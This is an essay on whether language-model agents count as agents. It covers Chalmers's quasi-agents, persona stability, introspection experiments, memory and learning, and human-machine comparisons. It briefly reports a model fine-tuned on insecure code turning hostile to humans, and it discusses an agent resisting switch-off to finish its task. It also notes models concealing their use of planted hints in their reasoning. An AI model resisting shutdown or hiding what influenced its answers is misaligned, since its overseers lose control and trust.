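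If agents became good at recognising important changes that nobody had foreseen, it would be hard to argue that computation can't pick out what matters in practice. Jaeger and colleagues could still say that the changes mattered only to the user, because even perfect performance wouldn't settle whether anything is at stake for the agent.

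## Where the comparison with human cognition breaks down

Having something at stake is not the only way people differ from the shop's agent. A person has one body and one life, whereas a company can run the same language model in thousands of conversations at once. People also learn as they go, and they can usually say why they did something. Some of these differences bear on whether a system is an agent, but others matter less than they seem to, because people are worse at some of these things than they think.

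### Which thing would be the agent

When someone asks a colleague for advice, it is obvious who answers, but when they ask a chatbot, there are several candidates for what is answering. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), argues that they are talking to a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as though it had the belief. This is Dennett's test for belief, but Chalmers does not claim that passing it makes a system a real believer.

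Chalmers admits that a system needs very little to have quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the shape of the flat. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that even ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, would have a quasi-desire to know more about its user. But the notion lets Chalmers ask which thing has the quasi-beliefs without first settling whether they are real beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out the candidates Chalmers considers and the objections to each.

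| Candidate | What it is | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network in general | It behaves very differently in different conversations, and no conversation changes it |
| Physical instance | A particular piece of hardware running the model | One conversation can move between computers, and one computer can handle many conversations |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation | The company may switch to another model partway through |
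| Thread | A series of instances, each of which takes over the conversation from the last | It can include quite different models |

Chalmers prefers the thread because each instance receives the record of the conversation so far, which works roughly like memory. He compares this to the TV series *Severance*, in which office workers have a work self and a home self that share a body but no memories. If memory makes someone the same person over time, each body contains two people. By the same reasoning, one network could give every user a different conversational partner.

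The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks nothing persists from one step of a conversation to the next. In a passage quoted in *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, he says the chatbot's character "does not correspond to any persisting entity anywhere in the world", any more than Frodo Baggins does. Chalmers replies that virtual things can persist without staying on one machine, as an online shopping cart does.

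Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch by looking at the information a model passes from one step to the next. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 sets of keys and values in each of 80 layers, for 100 positions). These links can carry plans, such as which rhyme will end a line. If a different model took over halfway through that line, it would receive the words but not the plan, and might produce a different rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin therefore think that the switch would bring in a new mind, if there are minds here at all.

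Having many links between steps means that a lot of information passes between them, but not that the information belongs to a single subject. Birch could also point out that the same model can rebuild all of this information from the transcript, as it usually does when a conversation moves to another computer. Congdon raises a problem for both Chalmers's view and Beckmann and Butlin's. If two models alternated token by token, he expects the text would still make sense, though he hasn't tried it. On the thread view, one partner would have written the text, while on the virtual-instance view, two partners would have taken turns within a sentence.

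Something can be an agent even if we don't know where it begins and ends. It is also hard to say exactly which cells belong to a slime mould that is splitting in two. But the uncertainty matters for actions that take time. If a chatbot promises to remind someone about her dentist's appointment on Friday, it is unclear what would still have to exist on Friday for the same agent to keep the promise.

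### Characters and the model that plays them

The candidates in the table do not include the character that the user seems to be talking to. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and colleagues compare this character to the hidden object in a game of Twenty Questions. A person who plays honestly picks an object and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot typically picks nothing and just gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user regenerated its last reply, it might reveal a different object. Shanahan and colleagues think the chatbot similarly keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, though they add that the model need not explicitly represent any of them.

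An actor who plays Hamlet is an agent because she has plans of her own, such as catching the last train home, but Hamlet is not an agent. On the role-play view, a language model is like an actor with no such plans, so neither the model nor the character it plays seems to be an agent. The role-play can still have real effects, because a model playing a jealous lover can send real emails if someone gives it an email account.

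Shanahan later asked Claude what it meant by "I", and *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) includes its replies. Claude said it was not a stable, persistent being. When he mentioned a parallel conversation, it described the two as equally valid expressions of "Claudeness". He thinks such answers are worth considering but does not treat them as reports of an inner life.

More recent evidence suggests that some characters are much more stable than the role-play view implies. Beckmann and Butlin review experiments in which researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then expressed hostility to humans in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers traced such changes to directions in a model's internal space that affect its character on almost any subject. In another experiment, researchers had three models play 275 characters. Only four directions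 accounted for 70% of the variation between characters in one model, compared with 8 and 19 in the others. The most important direction ran from roles such as librarian and teacher, which resemble the usual assistant, to ghosts and demons.

Preferences also seem to depend on the character a model is playing. One internal direction that tracks how much a model likes a task was strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email. When the model took on a malicious character, the same direction became strongly active for phishing. Beckmann and Butlin therefore add two candidates to the list: a character within one conversation, and a character across all the conversations in which a given model plays it.

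The intentional stance applies more easily to the helpful assistant than to the network that produces it. A network that helps one user and threatens another has no single set of goals that predicts what it will do, but the helpful assistant is fairly predictable. Congdon objects that one instruction to play a villain reverses the assistant's apparent beliefs. People also behave differently at work and at a family party, but they can usually remember in one setting how they behaved in the other, and they have the same obligations in both.

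### Explaining one's own behaviour

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

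People do something similar. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking passers-by to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have influenced them.

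Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's explanations of their own behaviour often matched what outsiders guessed. They concluded that people often infer their reasons from common-sense ideas about why anyone would act that way. Claude's explanation probably has a similar source, since its training texts contain far more descriptions of carrying the 1 than of what happens inside a neural network.

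A false explanation does not make the behaviour any less an action. The passer-by chose a pair of stockings even though she was wrong about why. The causal theory requires her beliefs and desires to cause what she does, but it doesn't require her to report them correctly. So Claude's mistake about how it does arithmetic is hardly a reason to deny that it acts, though it is a reason to distrust its explanations.

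### Whether models can introspect

Nisbett and Wilson thought people were much better at knowing what they were thinking than at knowing what had caused it. The arithmetic example tests only knowledge of causes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether models can report the contents of their internal states.

Lindsey recorded a model's activity while it read text in capital letters, and subtracted its activity on ordinary text. He then added the difference to the model's internal state during another conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 said it did, and connected the thought with loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the answer. The best models managed this only about 20% of the time, even with the injection at the right strength and layer. Lindsey also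 warns that they may have made up further details, such as that the thought felt "overly intense".

Another of his experiments bears more directly on agency because it concerns the difference between doing something and having it happen. He inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense. When he asked about it, the model answered that the word was an accident. When he also added "bread" to the model's internal state from before that reply, the model answered that it had meant to use the word. The model therefore seems to have used its earlier state to judge whether the word was its own.

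People can be fooled in a similar way. In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall reported an experiment in which they asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. People did not notice most of the swaps, and explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that Lindsey's first experiment shows introspection, because a model might detect that something was odd without detecting that anyone had altered its internal state. To separate these possibilities, they added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some topic but did not alter its internal state. Two open models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, often reported these trials as injections. The models also failed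 to tell the two kinds of trial apart when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as an answer.

Singh and colleagues also raise an objection that better scores would not answer. A dashboard warning light comes on when the oil pressure drops, but the car is not aware of its oil. Similarly, a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number got too high. For introspection in the strong sense, they require a model to have a state that is *about* another of its states. They think showing this would take evidence about the model's internal organisation as well as its answers.

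*Latent Introspection* (2026) responds to part of this criticism by arguing that prompts also change a model's internal state. A model that confuses prompts with injections may therefore have access to that state and be wrong only about what changed it. In the experiment, the researchers injected a concept during the first turn of a conversation and stopped injecting it before the second. The text was the same with or without the injection, yet under some prompts the model's answers carried information about which concept had been injected. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that affect whether a model reports an injection and where in the text the model locates it. Both results suggest that some reports depend on the state they describe. Neither shows the dedicated self-monitoring that Singh and colleagues ask for, and *Latent Introspection*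 doesn't claim to.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence on models' self-knowledge mixed. Models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models could, which suggests that they had some inside information. But their judgements about whether a sentence was grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than other models' judgements did. Models also used hints that researchers planted in questions, but mentioned them in only a minority of their written reasoning. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) also treats it as well established that models' self-reports are unreliable.

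Poor introspection counts against only the most demanding kind of agency in Dung's profile, which involves reflecting on one's reasons and accepting or rejecting them. A dog that fetches its lead has a simpler kind of agency, even though it cannot explain why it does so.

### Memory and learning compared

In people, remembering what happened and getting better at something usually go together, but one can happen without the other. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, which left him almost unable to form lasting memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while watching his hand in a mirror. He improved over three days, although he never remembered having done it before.

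A language agent with a notes file is close to the reverse. The shop's agent can read that it corrected the Irish postage yesterday, but the work didn't make it more skilled. The underlying model is unchanged, so the agent does better next time only if its notes contain something useful.

Molaison clearly acted when he did crosswords and held conversations, even though he formed no lasting memories of doing so. An agent therefore doesn't need lasting memories of what it has done. Molaison still learned from practice, though, so his case is a less useful guide to systems that neither form such memories nor learn from practice.

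Developers have good reasons to keep a model's weights fixed. Training a network on new material can damage what it learned before, and the experiments with insecure code show that a little further training can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. A company whose chatbot learned from every user would have to keep checking that it was still safe.

This difference between people and machines may not last. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) say that models whose behaviour is fixed after training are no longer enough for new tasks in new surroundings. They point to test-time training, which lets an agent adapt while it works. They also think learning is closely tied to agency, because anyone who acts on an expectation finds out whether it was right.

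A language agent could meet the causal definition even with fixed weights, which disqualify the frozen recommender. Suppose that a website's "save" button starts deleting drafts. An agent that reads the result of each action could notice the missing draft and save its work some other way. Its behaviour would then adapt to the changed effect, as the definition requires, without any change to its weights. It would have a better claim to agency than the frozen recommender, provided that we count its context window and notes as part of it.

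### What the system has to lose

Unlike a person, a language model will not starve if it does nothing for long enough. On the enactive account, this means it is not an agent, because an agent's norms come from having to maintain itself.

Chai and Railton are less demanding. They say that AI agents can experience setbacks and gains in pursuing their goals, and that these work as punishment and reward when the agents learn. That gives an agent something to lose in one sense. But a woman who loses a chess match has failed to reach her goal and is also disappointed, while a chess program that loses seems to have failed to reach its goal without being disappointed.

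A machine could have a reason to keep itself running without being alive. Chai and Railton warn that an agent may protect itself from interference so that it can finish its task. This resembles an animal's instinct for survival, except that an animal looks for food to stay alive, whereas this agent would stay running to do its job. We could test for the difference by trying to switch the agent off after it had finished. If it still resisted, staying in existence would look more like one of its goals and less like a means to them.

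It is also hard to say what it would mean for such a system to stop existing. A company can keep copies of a model, and a user can reopen a conversation after a year and continue from the next word, whereas an animal cannot be revived a year after it dies. Someone could build an agent that had to earn the money for its own computing and whose only copy would be deleted if it failed. That agent would be more like an organism, but it would still be unclear whether the model, the conversation or the character had died.

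Feelings help people recognise what matters. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient, Elliot, who had damage to the front of his brain after surgery for a tumour. He scored normally on intelligence tests but felt very little, and his practical decisions were disastrous. Chai and Railton leave open whether AI agents would need something like emotion to solve problems as broadly as people do. Elliot's case suggests that people need feelings to decide well, but it doesn't show that they need feelings to act, because he still acted.

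### Seeing agency in fluent text

Chalmers says he has received hundreds of emails from people who believe that a new being has gradually emerged from their conversations with a language model. They often give it a name, describe its beliefs and projects, and worry about its future.

Milder versions of this belief are common. In 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming reported a survey of 300 people in the United States, who rated how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences. About 67% gave it at least some possibility of being conscious, and people who used it more often gave higher ratings. The figure includes anyone who rated it above the lowest point on a 100-point scale, so some of them may have thought it barely possible. The survey measured beliefs about consciousness rather than agency, and someone could think that a chatbot acts without thinking that it feels anything.

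Fluent language used to be an excellent sign of an agent, because only people could hold a conversation. Chatbots learned to write from human writing, so they would be fluent whether or not they were agents. It still makes sense that people respond to fluency as a sign of agency, just as a frog reasonably snaps at a pellet that looks like a fly.

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that agency is a status people give to one another and sometimes to things, and they reject the assumption that people are trying to detect something in the machine. They cite a study in which some users, but not others, came to see a chatbot as an agent. They think the useful question is when people start treating AI systems as agents. They also suspect that companies have an interest in the answer, because a firm can try to blame "the agent" for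 harm that its own product causes.

That warning is worth taking seriously, but the theory behind it makes over-attribution hard to explain. If agency is only a status that people confer, then the people who wrote to Chalmers could hardly be mistaken to confer it. Timaite and Castelle can say that it is wrong to confer the status when this lets a company escape responsibility, but that would be a reason not to *treat* the chatbot as an agent and would leave open whether it is one.

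### Standards that people would fail

The opposite mistake is to take human performance as the standard for a mental ability while exaggerating how good that performance is. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation." Denying that a chatbot has reasons because it explains them wrongly would be an example, since the people who chose stockings explained theirs wrongly too.

Unequal tests have a similar effect. Earlier research had suggested that language models were worse than people at handling sentences with nested clauses, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are old". Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions and practice, while the models had received neither. When he gave large models a short prompt with examples, they did better than the people had and also handled deeper nesting.

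We can judge machines and people by the same standard and still take their differences into account. When a model solves hard equations but fails at something a six-year-old can do, we can learn something about how it works, even if adults make plenty of mistakes too. Buckner's complaint applies when critics treat a failure as proof that a machine lacks an ability but excuse the same failure in a person as a slip.

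Buckner and Raphaël Millière describe a related mistake, the redescription fallacy, which is to argue that a system can't have some mental ability because we can describe what it does in simpler terms, such as statistics or next-word prediction. Even when the description is true, the conclusion doesn't follow. They compare the argument to saying that a piano can't produce harmony because it is only a set of hammers hitting strings.

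A low-level description can still show that a system lacks an ability, if someone explains why nothing that fits the description could have it. For example, the design of a transformer stops its representation of a word from including anything that comes later in the text. Calling a system "just statistics" doesn't explain why it would lack an ability. Enactivists don't commit the fallacy, because they argue that agency depends on a specific activity, self-maintenance, that language models lack.

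Exposing the fallacy removes one bad argument against the claim that language models think, but it doesn't show that they do. Ned Block's machine illustrates that a system can converse impressively and still be as simple inside as its critics say.

### The Michigan comparison of human and artificial agency

Chai and Railton try to avoid both mistakes by comparing people and machines on several capacities at once:

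1. representing the surroundings, oneself and the available options
2. having goals and directing resources towards them
3. estimating how good each option would be
4. choosing on that basis
5. planning ahead and monitoring progress
6. learning when results differ from expectations
7. doing all this more or less independently

Like Dung, they describe each agent by a profile instead of ranking agents on a single scale. A sponge larva scores low on this profile, but it can swim towards light, avoid threats and find a place to settle on a reef. They give a similar profile to a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room, and see little reason to deny that both are agents of a limited kind. An enactivist would distinguish the two, because only the larva keeps itself alive.

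People are agents to a much higher degree than today's AI systems. They also remember particular events, have feelings, plan jointly and regulate themselves by shared norms. Today's AI agents can form plans and sub-goals, but their final goals mostly come from people, while humans revise even their own final goals. Chai and Railton don't think people must always supply an AI system's final goals. They argue that the more of a system's responses are built in, the less flexibly it can adapt.

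They sometimes judge chatbots more quickly than their own approach recommends. They say that a language model by itself is "just" a statistical model, which would commit the redescription fallacy if they stopped there. But they add that it can act only in response to prompts, a real limitation that tools and a loop can reduce. They also say that chatbots lack a unified self and so only simulate traits such as being supportive, without considering the evidence that chatbots have stable characters.

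They don't think lacking a unified self rules out agency, however. Corporations have no single mind, yet they pursue goals, own property and outlive their members, and courts can fine them. This shows that an agent need not have a unified self of its own. But a corporation makes its decisions through people who do have one, so it doesn't show that agency could exist where nothing has a unified self. The sponge larva is a better example of that, if it is an agent at all.

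Identity is also a problem for the comparison with corporations. A corporation has a registered name, so a court can fine it this year for what it did last year. Chai and Railton point out that even the agent that drives an autonomous car is partly a program running elsewhere, and that companies continually update and replace such systems. By the time anyone tried to hold an AI system responsible, the model might have changed, the conversation might be over, and the same character might be running on a different network.
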